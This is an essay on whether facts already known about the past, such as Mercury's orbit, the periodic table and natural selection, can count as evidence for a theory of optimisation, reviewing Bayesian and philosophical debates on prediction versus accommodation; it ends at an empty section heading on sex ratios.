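# When do retrodictions count as evidence for a theory of optimisation?

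## What a theory of optimisation claims, and what it means to explain the past with it

An optimisation process searches among possibilities and makes some kinds of outcome far more likely than chance would. Human planning is one example, and natural selection is another, in which variants of living things arise and those that reproduce best become common. A theory of optimisation is a general account of how such processes work, how fast they improve things and what they produce. Some writers on artificial intelligence want such a theory because a machine able to design things well would also be an optimisation process, and they want to know how it would behave before anyone builds it.

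Evidence for a theory of optimisation is hard to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has worked on such a theory since at least 2008, acknowledged this in a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In the transcript, he counts "only two major datapoints", natural selection and humans, and grants that everyone had already seen what both of them did. Anything his theory gets right about either was therefore already known. The same worry ran through his earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which they disagreed over what the theory implies about the historical record (Yudkowsky and Hanson 2008, *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*). A critic can fairly ask what explaining a known fact is worth, since people can explain almost anything once they know how it turned out.

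### Blind search and cumulative search

A lock has ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, and only one of its ten billion settings opens it. A thief who tries settings at random, and learns from each failure only that it failed, will probably need billions of tries. If each dial clicks when it reaches its right number, the thief can set the dials one at a time and will need at most a hundred tries. The thief needs fewer tries, without being any cleverer, because the clicks reveal partial success, which the thief can keep and build on.

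Natural selection is a cumulative search of this sort. An animal with slightly better eyes leaves more offspring, the offspring inherit the eyes, and later changes start from there. But selection has no foresight, so it mostly can't reach a design that would be excellent when complete but harmful when half complete, like a lock without clicks. This is already a claim about the past, because if it is true, living things should look like the end of a long series of steps, most of which were of some use, or at least did little harm, when they happened.

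Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes a way to put a number on what a search has achieved. Rank all the possible outcomes by how well they serve the aim of the process. Count those at least as good as the one it reached, and divide by the total. The smaller this fraction, the smaller the target, and the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal gives the "optimization power" in bits:

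bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

Opening the lock scores about 33 bits, since ten billion is a little over 2 to the power of 33. Both thieves get the same score, which supports one reader's complaint, in a comment on the essay, that the measure leaves out the number of trials. Yudkowsky's formula measures how improbable the result would have been without a search. A theory of optimisation also has to include how much improvement a given amount of searching produces. This addition gives the theory implications about history that could turn out to be false.

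The measure also assumes that somebody knows the aim. If someone tosses a coin thirty times and records the results, anyone can claim afterwards that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence and achieved 30 bits of optimisation by getting it. The essay takes a sensible answer from the study of data compression. Calling something an optimiser is worthwhile only if stating its aim and power shortens the description of what happens by more than the length of the statement. An observer has to use some of the evidence to work out what the process aims at and how strong it is, and only the rest can support the theory. No evidence is left in the coin example, because the supposed aim is as long as the sequence. Much is left for natural selection, because an aim that takes a few words to state, leaving more copies of one's genes, covers the anatomy of millions of species.

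### Three ways for a theory to reach a fact about the past

A retrodiction is a fact about the past that someone derives from a theory, whether or not anyone already knew it. Some retrodictions are much stronger evidence for a theory than others.

Suppose a biologist proposes that beetles on islands evolve shorter wings the windier the island, because wind carries long-winged beetles out to sea. She has measured the beetles on twelve islands, and she uses those measurements to set the steepness of her curve relating wing length to wind. The steepness is a free parameter, a quantity that a theory leaves open and that someone sets by looking at data. When the curve then gives the right wing lengths for the twelve islands, this is accommodation, which means that she built the theory to fit facts she already had.

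Some months later she comes across an 1890 museum catalogue that lists wing lengths from a thirteenth island, and the curve matches those too. Any entomologist could have looked them up for over a century, but she didn't use them to form her idea or draw the curve, so they are use-novel.

Her theory also implies that the beetles of one sheltered island had short wings ten thousand years ago, when the island was much windier. She publishes this claim, and the next summer a colleague digs the fossils out of a bog. Her claim is an advance prediction because she stated it before anyone knew whether it was true, even though the beetles had died ten thousand years earlier.

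Philosophers took some time to distinguish these cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the early literature reserved "prediction" for consequences that nobody had verified when the theory was made, and Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos both kept a condition of this kind. Awkwardly, this made the support for a theory depend on when somebody happened to learn a fact. In 1973 Elie Zahar shifted attention to the problem the theorist was trying to solve and what she used to solve it. In 1982 Michael Gardner gave the name "use-novelty" to cases where the theorist did not build the theory to fit the fact. *State of the field*, a 2013 survey of the debate, reports that "novel" had come to mean roughly use-novel.

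Jarrett Leplin, among others, thinks this is no improvement. If two biologists publish the same curve but only one had consulted the catalogue, it seems odd that the thirteenth island should support the curve in one paper and not in the other. What a theorist hoped, knew or intended is a fact about her, not about beetles. Gardner also raised the practical worry that a theorist who knows a fact may shape her theory around it without noticing. This is nearly unavoidable for theories of optimisation, because everyone who has written one already knew that natural selection took billions of years to produce humans and that humans built cities within several thousand years of starting to farm.

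*State of the field* suggests treating doubtful cases as accommodation and giving them whatever credit accommodation deserves. Some philosophers, including Ronald Giere, held that it deserves none, because a fact used in building a theory could not have refuted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a counterexample from Colin Howson, in which someone draws a ticket from an urn of black and white tickets in unknown proportion, puts it back, and repeats this a thousand times. If 300 of the draws are black, the natural hypothesis is that about 30% of the tickets are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was derived from them.

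Howson is right that the draws from the urn support the figure of 30%, but they give almost no support to the assumption behind it, that every draw had the same chance of coming out black. A count of 100 or 700 would have fitted that assumption equally well, with a different percentage. Similarly, the twelve islands are good evidence for how steep the beetles' curve is, if wind shortens wings in the way the biologist says, but weaker evidence that it does.

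### The number 51

To say how much a fact supports a theory one needs the probability that the theory gives to the fact, supposing the theory is true. This is the theory's likelihood for that fact. Dividing it by a rival's likelihood for the same fact gives the likelihood ratio, and the rule for changing one's mind, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is a multiplication:

odds after seeing the fact = odds before × likelihood ratio

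Yudkowsky's essay *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* illustrates this with a number between 0 and 99, such as the last two digits of the price of a bag of walnuts. A precise theory puts 90% on 51 and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 99 numbers. A vague theory puts 90% on the fifties, or 9% on each of the ten numbers. If the price ends in 51, both theories gave 90% to something that happened, but the precise theory gave 51 ten times the probability that the vague theory did. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10 to 1, and someone who began with even odds should now be about 91% confident in the precise theory.

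Even odds may be the wrong starting point. There are a hundred theories of the form "always this number" and only ten of the form "always in this decade". If the two groups are equally plausible as a whole, each precise theory starts with a tenth of the probability of each vague one. The odds are then 1 to 10 for the precise theory of 51 against the vague theory that includes it, and a single observation of 51 only makes the two equally probable. The essay adds a theory of complete ignorance, on which all hundred numbers are equally likely, and gives it a much higher starting probability because it is simple and has no variants. If these three theories are the only candidates, the probabilities change as follows.

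| Theory | Probability it gives to 51 | At the start | After one 51 | After a second 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51, nine times in ten | 90% | 0.5% | 23.7% | 88.9% |
| In the fifties, nine times in ten | 9% | 4.7% | 23.7% | 8.9% |
| Any number, all equally likely | 1% | 94.8% | 52.6% | 2.2% |

Precision helps a theory only when its predictions are right. If three weeks' prices had ended in 52, 51 and 58, the precise theory would have given that run a probability of about one in a million, and the vague theory about one in a thousand.

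The calculation does not depend on when anybody wrote the theories down. A theory that gives a price of 51 a probability of 90% does so whether the shopper reads the price tomorrow or read it last year. In the essay's words, the rule that scientists must predict in advance is "a moral custom and not a theorem".

A shopper who sees 51 and only then announces the theory of 51 has used the answer to pick one theory out of a hundred. The starting odds already account for this. The essay's clearest illustration is a coin tossed ten times. The theory that the coin is rigged to give exactly the sequence that came up makes that sequence certain, and so about a thousand times as likely as it would be with a fair coin. But the result is no reason to suspect the coin. If the chance of rigging was 1% at the outset, that 1% had to cover all 1,024 possible sequences the coin could be rigged to give. The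 one version that fits the result started at about a thousandth of 1% and rises to 1%, the same as the original chance of any rigging. If the same sequence comes up a second time, however, the odds become about 10 to 1 that the coin is rigged.

The second run of tosses plays the same role for the coin as the thirteenth island does for the beetles. This also partly answers Leplin. On the Bayesian account, the biologist's state of mind matters only as evidence of how many other curves she could and would have drawn if the islands had been different. We would not need to know what she had read if we could count those curves directly.

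### Why people need the date all the same

For most theories about history, nobody has written out a probability for each way the past might have gone. People rely instead on a sense that the explanation fits. Probabilities over all the possible results must sum to one, so raising one means lowering another. A feeling of fit has no such constraint, so a person can feel it strongly about one result and, in another conversation, just as strongly about the opposite.

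Yudkowsky takes his example from the witch trials. In 1631 Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, described how their judges reasoned. The judges took a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, since witches take care to appear virtuous. Fear in prison showed a guilty conscience, and calm was the bold front that witches put on. If a woman ran away when she heard of the accusation, that proved her guilt, and if she stayed, the devil had held her back.

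Each inference sounds plausible alone, but arithmetic shows that the two in each pair can't both be right. Suppose that 60 in 100 real witches would show fear in prison, compared with 50 in 100 innocent women. Fear then favours guilt by 60 to 50. But 40 in 100 witches would stay calm, compared with 50 in 100 innocent women, so calm favours innocence by 50 to 40. Whatever the numbers, if fear is evidence of guilt, calm is evidence against it. The judges would have discovered this if they had written down beforehand what they would conclude from each.

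Spee could see the pattern because he was confessor to many women and heard every branch of the argument. Anyone who attended a single trial heard only one branch, which may have sounded reasonable. Readers of a theory about the whole course of life on Earth are in the same position, because evolution on this planet ran only once. They hear why the theory leads one to expect what happened, but not what its author would have said if humans had appeared a billion years sooner or had taken a million years to get from farming to factories. A prediction written down in advance is a crude remedy, but it works for people who cannot do the calculation, and that includes nearly everyone.

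Explanations after the fact can still have value, and the essay defends them with the example of Darwin. In the nineteenth century, natural selection made no quantitative predictions, had no known mechanism of inheritance, and mostly explained what naturalists had already seen. It also clashed with the physics of the day, which held that the Sun could have burned for at most 40 million years, too short a time for evolution. Biologists accepted it anyway, and they were right. The example is slightly weaker support than it seems, because Yudkowsky chose it knowing that the theory had turned out to be right, and the essay also describes a theory that turned out to be wrong. Eighteenth-century chemists held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. They had not predicted that a flame would go out in a closed jar, but after seeing it happen, they explained that the air had become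 saturated with phlogiston. According to Yudkowsky, their theory ruled out nothing, so it had no more content than the theory of complete ignorance about the walnuts.

Theories of optimisation are mostly verbal, as Darwin's was, and seldom assign 90% probability to an exact figure. They can still gain strong support if there are many facts to test them against. Suppose a theory answers ten yes-or-no questions with 80% confidence and gets eight right. The results favour it over coin-tossing by only about 7 to 1, but at the same rate over fifty questions the ratio is about 15,000 to 1. This calculation assumes that the answers are independent, and Yudkowsky's two data points differ greatly in how many independent tests they provide. A theory about what natural selection builds can be tested against millions of species, many of which evolved the same feature separately, while a theory about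 what happens once a species begins to plan, write and build machines can be tested against only one.

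## Mercury's orbit and the periodic table: known facts against new predictions

Some of the best early evidence for Einstein's general theory of relativity was a fact that astronomers had known for over fifty years. Mercury orbits the Sun in an ellipse that itself slowly turns, so the planet's closest point to the Sun, its perihelion, moves forward with each orbit. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement, but in 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier showed that it could not explain all of it. Newton's theory did not explain the remainder, which later astronomers put at about 43 arcseconds a century, or one degree in more than eight thousand years.

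### A calculation with nothing to adjust

Einstein derived the remainder in November 1915. According to his theory, an orbit turns on each revolution by an extra angle, in radians, of

extra turn = 6πGM ÷ (c² × a × (1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a half the length of the ellipse, and e a measure of how far the ellipse departs from a circle. For Mercury this comes to about a tenth of an arcsecond. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. Scientists had measured every quantity in the formula for other purposes, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. He wrote that the discovery gave him heart palpitations, according to Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*

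Earlier explanations of the drift relied on adjustable quantities. Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, whose mass and distance he could choose to produce the right effect. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades and never found it. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall noticed that the drift would also follow if gravity weakened with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of Newton's 2. Hall's law fit Mercury's orbit as well as Einstein's later would, but Hall had chosen the exponent to match the drift, and he could have matched a drift of 20 or 80 arcseconds just as easily. He had therefore accommodated the drift, whereas for Einstein it was use-novel. Within ten years, astronomers studying the Moon had ruled out Hall's exponent.

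Einstein's theory was slightly less independent of the Mercury data than philosophers usually suggest. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated Mercury's drift from an earlier version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds, and Einstein later listed this failure among his reasons for dropping that version. If the final equations had also given 18, he might have kept looking. But he tried only a few sets of equations, so he was unlikely to get within a few per cent of the right answer by luck.

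The theory also predicted in advance that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, and British astronomers tested this during the eclipse of 1919. Yet Howson reports that practically all physicists, then and now, have regarded Mercury's drift as the more powerful evidence. The eclipse results were messier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two expeditions produced three results, one of which seemed to refute Einstein, and the astronomers discarded it because the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2017), in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson*, concludes that a result's value as evidence depends on how well it tests the theory, whether or not the result is new. Old data even have an advantage, which the encyclopedia credits to Finnur Dellsén, because the people who collected them are less likely to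 have manipulated them to suit the theory. Le Verrier, for example, could not have done so because he published his figures before Einstein proposed his theory.

### Why a known fact seems to support nothing

Many philosophers use "probability" to mean a person's degree of belief at a particular time, and hold that a fact supports a theory when learning it raises the person's belief in the theory. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, showed that this goes wrong for facts the person already knows. Write T for general relativity and E for Mercury's drift. Bayes' theorem then reads

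P(T given E) = P(T) × P(E given T) ÷ P(E)

By 1915 astronomers accepted the drift, so P(E) was 1. Someone certain of the drift stays certain of it when supposing that relativity is true, so P(E given T) was also 1. The right-hand side then equals P(T), which means the drift gives relativity no support. Slight doubt about the drift barely changes this result. If an astronomer was 99% sure of the drift, and relativity implies it, becoming certain of it could raise her confidence in relativity only from 10% to 10.1%.

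This is the problem of old evidence, and it also applies to theories older than Einstein's. Copernicus argued from observations astronomers had made over many centuries, and Newton argued for universal gravitation from laws Kepler had already published. If known facts cannot support a theory, these arguments gave no one a reason to believe Copernicus or Newton.

Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), distinguished two puzzles that Glymour had raised together. The first is why Einstein became more confident in his theory in November 1915, although he had learned nothing new about Mercury. The second is why a physicist today calls the drift in Mercury's orbit good evidence for relativity, even though thinking about it no longer changes her confidence in the theory.

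### Imagining that nobody had measured the drift

In 1984 Howson proposed a remedy that suits today's physicist. She should remove the drift in Mercury's orbit from what she believes, then ask how much learning of it would change her odds on relativity.

Glymour had already explained why this is difficult. Someone who has tossed a coin three times and seen two heads can go back to what she believed before the tosses, but it is hard to say which earlier state of belief a physicist should go back to for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Le Verrier calculated the anomaly in the middle of the nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher value around 1890 using new figures for the masses of the planets. Both relied on an approximation that nobody had proved sound, so the whole anomaly might have been a mathematical mistake. In 1912 Eric Doolittle finally got nearly the same value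 as Newcomb by a method that avoided the approximation. The physicist would also have to remove every other belief that depends on the anomaly, and without it some of the theories she is comparing might never have existed.

By 2017 Howson had abandoned his own remedy, which was to reason as if the drift in Mercury's orbit were unknown. He did so partly because it is hard to separate that belief from the others entangled with it, and partly because the remedy violates the rules it was meant to preserve. If probabilities are a person's actual beliefs, someone who knows about the drift must give it a probability of 1, and pretending otherwise is incoherent. Howson instead came to treat a probability as a relation between statements, like a looser form of logical implication. A physicist can then leave the drift out of the listed background information and work out how probable each theory makes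 the drift, without pretending not to know about it.

Howson gives the observed drift as 45 arcseconds, plus or minus 5. Einstein's theory gives 43, and Newton's, with no unseen matter added, gives zero. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the likelihood ratio in favour of Einstein's theory is about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

That figure depends heavily on the choice of rival. Howson takes Newton's theory to be the only serious alternative in 1915, but astronomers had also seriously considered unseen matter near the Sun. A Newtonian who allows for such matter, but doesn't know how much there is, might spread her probability evenly over drifts from 0 to 100 arcseconds. The observed drift would then favour Einstein's theory over hers by only about 7 to 1. The rest of the case against her has to come from other evidence, such as the failure to find Vulcan.

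We also cannot calculate how probable the drift would be under theories that nobody has thought of yet. Glymour objects to adding up the known rivals because the possibility that an unknown theory is true needs a probability too, and no rule supplies one. In *Problem of Old Evidence*, Abram Demski similarly observes that Bayesians typically escape the problem by pretending that all the hypotheses were there from the beginning. The table of prices ending in 51 relied on this pretence, but nobody in 1914 could have listed the final theory of relativity.

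A large likelihood ratio is also not enough on its own, as the rigged coin example shows. Howson's argument therefore requires relativity to have been somewhat plausible before anyone considered Mercury. He argues that it was, because the theory was simple and coherent, and reproduced Newton's law where gravity is weak. How plausible it was matters a great deal if the ratio is 7, but hardly at all if it is 10¹⁷.

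### Learning what a theory implies

A year before Howson made his proposal, Garber allowed that imagining we didn't know a fact might work for today's physicist, but said it could not explain the actual rise in Einstein's confidence. Einstein learned in 1915 that his theory implied the drift in Mercury's orbit, and Garber proposed that this mathematical discovery confirmed the theory.

The standard theory of probability cannot represent such a discovery, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. An ideal reasoner would see all the consequences of a theory as soon as she heard it. Garber found this absurd. He thought that not knowing the smallest prime above one million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. He therefore treated "T implies E" as a separate statement that a person can be unsure about. He required only that someone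 who accepts both T and "T implies E" also accept E.

He then proved that a person can coherently hold beliefs of this kind on which learning "T implies E" raises the probability of T. The proof does not show when the probability should rise. Richard Jeffrey tried to fill this gap in the same year. He assumed that learning that a theory either implies the drift or rules it out, without learning which, should not lower a person's confidence in the theory. John Earman found that, under this assumption, if she thought the two implications equally likely, discovering that the theory implies the drift must at least double her confidence. This is impossible if she was already more than half convinced.

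Jan Sprenger (2014), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, makes a simpler objection to Jeffrey. A theory that makes definite claims is worth investigating, but making more claims shouldn't make it more probable, because it then has more ways to be wrong.

Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, replaced implication with explanation. They consider two statements, that the theory explains the fact satisfactorily and that its nearest competitor does. They show that if these statements bear on the theory in four plausible ways, learning that the theory explains the fact makes the theory more probable, however probable the fact already is. Roughly, the conditions require that the theory be more probable when it explains the fact than when it doesn't, with the competitor's success held fixed. Critics can reasonably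 reply that these conditions assume much of what needed proving.

Sprenger combines Garber's idea with Howson's. He writes R for "T implies E" and makes three assumptions about the beliefs of a competent scientist who does not know all the observations:

- If relativity is true and implies the drift, the drift is certain.
- If relativity is false, learning what it implies does not change the probability of the drift. Sprenger's example is Steven, who has had to cancel a skiing trip and remarks that he would have bought a new jacket if he had gone. His remark is no reason to expect him to buy one now.
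- If relativity is true but does not imply the drift, the drift is not too probable. Exactly, its probability must be below the odds of R if T is true, divided by the odds of R if T is false. If R and T are independent, that limit is 1.

He proves from these that learning R raises the probability of T, with E already given. Suppose a physicist starts with 10% confidence in relativity and thinks there is a 30% chance that it implies the drift. If relativity is true but doesn't imply the drift, she gives the drift a 20% chance. If relativity is false, she gives it a 5% chance. Taking the drift into account raises her confidence in relativity to 49%. Discovering that relativity implies the drift then raises it to 69%.

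Garber and Sprenger both conclude that a theorist who builds a theory to fit a fact gains nothing from noting that it fits, because she already knew it would. This is true, but we learn little from it about how well supported her theory is. If the physicist in the example had known from the start that relativity implied the drift, she would have gone straight to 69% on taking the drift into account, and ended as confident as she did by discovering the implication later. If a theory built to fit a fact deserves less belief, it must be because it deserved less to begin with, as Hall's exponent did because he had so many others to choose from.

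Howson rejects the whole family of solutions. Whether relativity implies a drift of 43 arcseconds is a question of mathematics, and he finds it bizarre that mathematics alone could confirm a theory about gravity. The discovery raised Einstein's confidence, but a drug could have done that too, without being evidence for the theory. Howson seems right, because the same correct calculation would have counted against relativity if Mercury had drifted by 80 arcseconds.

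Philosophers have not settled how a known fact can support a theory. Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, says that Glymour made an elementary error, while Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, report that nobody considers any of the solutions definitive. They propose that a theory gains support as people become more confident that it is the only way to account for the known fact. That fits the history of Mercury well, since Einstein's explanation looked better as astronomers ruled out places where the proposed planet Vulcan could be. On this view, someone who defends a theory of optimisation with known history has to show that other accounts of the same history do worse. People have put far less effort into constructing those accounts than astronomers put into looking for Vulcan.

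### Sixty-three known elements and three new ones

In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the 63 known elements by atomic weight and found that similar chemical properties recurred at regular intervals. The pattern left gaps, and in 1871 he described in detail three elements that he expected to fill them. Chemists found all three within fifteen years.

Mendeleev expected one undiscovered element to resemble aluminium, with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density about 5.9 times that of water. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium in 1875 and measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev wrote that the figure should be about 5.9, and when Lecoq purified his sample and measured again, he got 5.9. Two more of the elements Mendeleev predicted were discovered later, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886. He had predicted an atomic weight of 72 for germanium, and the actual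 value is 72.6.

Mendeleev later predicted two elements lighter than hydrogen, neither of which exists. He also put tellurium before iodine because of their properties, and wrongly rejected the measurements showing that tellurium had the higher atomic weight. Physicists later found that the elements are ordered by nuclear charge, which usually gives the same order as atomic weight but doesn't for these two. Mendeleev therefore had some freedom to choose which measurements to accept, so his table's fit to the known elements counts for a little less as evidence.

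In the familiar story, the periodic table's fit to the known elements impressed few chemists, and its successful predictions of new ones won them over. The historian Stephen Brush found some truth in this, concluding that the novelty of the new elements did help. By contrast, his studies of other episodes, including the bending of starlight and the revival of the Big Bang theory, mostly showed that scientists gave no extra credit for prediction.

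Eric Scerri and John Worrall examined the same history in 2001 and reached a different conclusion. They point out that the Royal Society awarded its 1882 Davy Medal jointly to Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, who had drawn up a similar table without making such detailed predictions, and that the published speech did not mention Mendeleev's predictions. They give equal weight to the discovery of argon in 1894. Mendeleev had not predicted argon, and his table had no place for it. Chemists added a new column for argon and its relatives, and this accommodation also became part of the case for the table.

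What persuaded chemists to accept the periodic table is a separate question from what should have persuaded them. The discovery of a new element makes news, and people may accept a theory because they have heard of it. The medal is also weak evidence either way, since a committee's speech need not list its members' reasons.

### Guessing a hundred tosses

Philosophers have disagreed since at least the seventeenth century about whether facts discovered after a theory support it more strongly than facts already known. Patrick Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, counts Leibniz, Huygens and Popper among those who thought they do, and Mill and Keynes among those who denied it. *State of the field* illustrates the intuition that timing matters with a hypothetical scientist who pretends to have predicted data she already had. Her lie seems to undermine her results,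 and Michael Gardner compared it to fabricating an experiment.

Maher explains the intuition with two people and a coin. One watches 99 tosses, which show no pattern, then recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. The other lists a hundred results before anyone tosses the coin, ending with heads, and her first 99 turn out to be correct. Both have given the same hundred results, yet most people would be far more confident of heads on the hundredth toss after watching the second person.

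The woman's 99 correct predictions suggest that she has a reliable method. The chance of guessing them all is one in 2⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. Even if only one person in a trillion could foresee coin tosses, foresight would still be more likely than luck by about 6 × 10¹⁷ to 1. The man who recited tosses he had already seen has shown no sign of a method, so the chance of heads on the next toss is still a half. Maher sees Mendeleev's case the same way. Mendeleev's successful predictions of gallium and scandium added only two elements to the 63 that already fitted, but they suggested that his method could be trusted for his next prediction.

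In 1991 Howson and the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that Maher's arguments do not support a general rule about dates, and they doubted the assumptions behind his proofs. The coin example is unlike most of science because the onlooker knows nothing about how the woman produced her list. If she revealed that she controlled the coin with a magnet, he could inspect the magnet and would no longer need her record of success to judge whether it worked. Scientists usually publish the reasons for their theories, so others can assess those reasons directly.

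Marc Lange found another weakness by changing the tosses. Suppose that the 99 results alternate between tails and heads, and both people say that the hundredth will be tails. It then makes little difference who spoke first, because anyone can see what links the results. In Maher's version the results look like an arbitrary list, and only the woman's success suggests that something connects them. Lange concludes that prediction tends to go with theories whose parts are connected. Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that even Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which the order of events matters.

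Roger White defends a stronger form of Maher's idea. He compares a theorist to an archer and asks why she hit on a theory that fits the data. If she designed it to fit, that fully explains the match, but if she didn't, the match suggests that her methods aim reliably at the truth. White thinks knowing whether she designed it to fit is useful even to someone who has read everything she wrote, because nobody fully understands how reliable scientific judgment is.

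Eric Barnes argues in *The Paradox of Predictivism* that a successful prediction supports a theory more when the scientist committed herself to it more firmly before she had the evidence. A psychic who correctly foretold a stranger's future in long and precise detail would make even clairvoyance somewhat credible. Mendeleev signalled that he had other reasons to trust his table when he committed himself to the existence of missing elements. Once those elements were discovered, chemists had grounds to trust his reasons too.

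Le Verrier's career shows that a method can succeed in one case and fail in another. In 1846 he used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of an unknown planet, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of it. He then applied the same reasoning to Mercury and predicted another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. His method relied on Newton's law, which isn't accurate enough close to the Sun to account for Mercury's orbit. Someone who has shown good judgment about natural selection could fail in the same way when reasoning about machines that improve themselves, if those machines break an assumption they never had reason to notice.

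### Which facts a theory needed

Elie Zahar and Worrall think that dates matter only because they tend to show which facts a theorist used to build a theory. Worrall divides a theory into a core idea and some free parameters. In the wave theory of light, the core idea is that light is a wave, and the wavelength of sodium light is a free parameter. Someone can calculate that wavelength by shining sodium light through two slits and measuring the bright and dark stripes. On Worrall's account the stripes, like the measurements from the beetles' twelve islands, support the parameter's value but not the core idea. If the same wavelength then gives the right pattern for a single slit, the new pattern supports the core idea.

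Worrall's test is whether the theorist needed the fact to arrive at the theory, regardless of whether she had it in mind. This largely answers Leplin's objection that a theorist's thoughts have no bearing on whether her theory is true. Anyone can check that Hall's exponent was fitted to Mercury's precession and that Einstein's equations yield the 43 arcseconds without such fitting. A theory stated only in words is harder to check. If someone says that human intelligence led to faster progress because brains can improve things that evolution cannot, it's unclear how much of that explanation they would have given if progress had been slower.

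### A curve that fits too well

Measurements contain noise, and a flexible enough theory will fit the noise too. This is called overfitting, and Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that the risk of overfitting is one good reason to prefer predictions to retrodictions.

Suppose the biologist studying island beetles visits six islands with winds of strength 1 to 6 and measures wings of length 39, 35, 33, 33, 30 and 28, in tenths of a millimetre. Her measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of a tenth of a millimetre. She tries four curves, ranging from a flat line, which has one adjustable number, to a curve with six, which can pass through all six points exactly. She then visits two more islands, one with a wind strength of 0 and wings of length 41, and the other with a wind strength of 7 and wings of length 27.

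To compare the curves before she sails, she can use a criterion that the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike derived in 1973:

score = log(probability of the data on the best-fitting version of the curve) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. Akaike showed that this quantity estimates how well a type of curve will predict new data. With errors of the size assumed here, the logarithm equals minus half the sum of the squared misses, apart from a constant, the same for every curve, that the table omits.

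| Curve | Adjustable numbers | Sum of squared misses on the six islands | Akaike score | Forecast for the calm island (actual 41) | Forecast for the windy island (actual 27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 1 | 74 | −38 | 33 | 33 |
| Sloping line | 2 | 4 | −4 | 40 | 26 |
| Cubic curve | 4 | 1.3 | −4.7 | 45.7 | 22.3 |
| Curve through every point | 6 | 0 | −6 | 26 | 54 |

Each additional adjustable number improves the fit to the six islands. The curve that fits them perfectly puts the longest wings on the windiest island, the opposite of the effect the biologist thinks wind has. The sloping line is off by 1 on each new island. It also has the best Akaike score, so she could have chosen it without data from the new islands.

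The criterion is reliable only when there are many more data points than adjustable numbers, and six islands are too few to trust it closely. It also estimates only how well a curve will predict new data of the same kind as the old. The cubic curve scored only slightly worse than the sloping line, but its error on the two new islands was nearly five times as large, because both islands lay outside the range of winds she had studied. Extending a curve from human history into the future has the same problem.

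Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds her theory on part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If other scientists can see both theories and calculate their Akaike scores, it doesn't matter who predicted what. But if they don't know how the theories were built, or can't score them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, so they have reason to trust her more.

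Theories of optimisation mostly fall under the second description. Nobody can count the adjustable numbers in a verbal explanation of why evolution was slow and technology fast. The author can decide which events to count as improvements, where one era ends and the next begins, and which exceptions to explain away. Peter Lipton calls this "fudging" and, like Gardner, doubts that scientists always notice when they do it. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, some defenders of phlogiston said it had negative weight. If a theory fits a fact its author could not have known, that is some protection against fudging, because she could not have adjusted the theory to fit it.

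### The war with the Gurkhas

Howson's old remedy required people to imagine not knowing a fact. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people do this badly. He gave students a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them how probable each of four outcomes had been, based on the passage. He told one group nothing more, and told each of four other groups that a different one of the outcomes had happened.

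| Outcome | Average probability from students told no outcome | Average probability from students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

All five groups had read the same account of the war. The last column adds up to 170%, but it would add up to about 100%, as the middle one does, if knowing the outcome had not affected the students' judgment. The ending they had heard also changed which parts of the passage they thought mattered.

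In another experiment, Fischhoff asked students who knew an outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still gave it too high a probability. Others overestimated how well students without the answer had guessed. Most of these people did not realise the information had influenced them, so warning them to be careful would probably not have been enough.

Readers judging what a theory of optimisation implies about history are like the students who knew how the war ended. They already know that intelligence evolved and that technology accelerated, so an argument that these things were to be expected will seem stronger to them than it is. Nobody can test the argument on readers who have never heard of cities and factories. Einstein's readers did not have this problem with Mercury, because they could put the mass of the Sun and the size of the orbit into his formula and get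 43 arcseconds per century whether or not they knew the answer. A theory without a formula can come closest to this by making claims about many particular cases, including some its readers have never looked up.

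## Sex ratios: a theory of natural selection tested on living species

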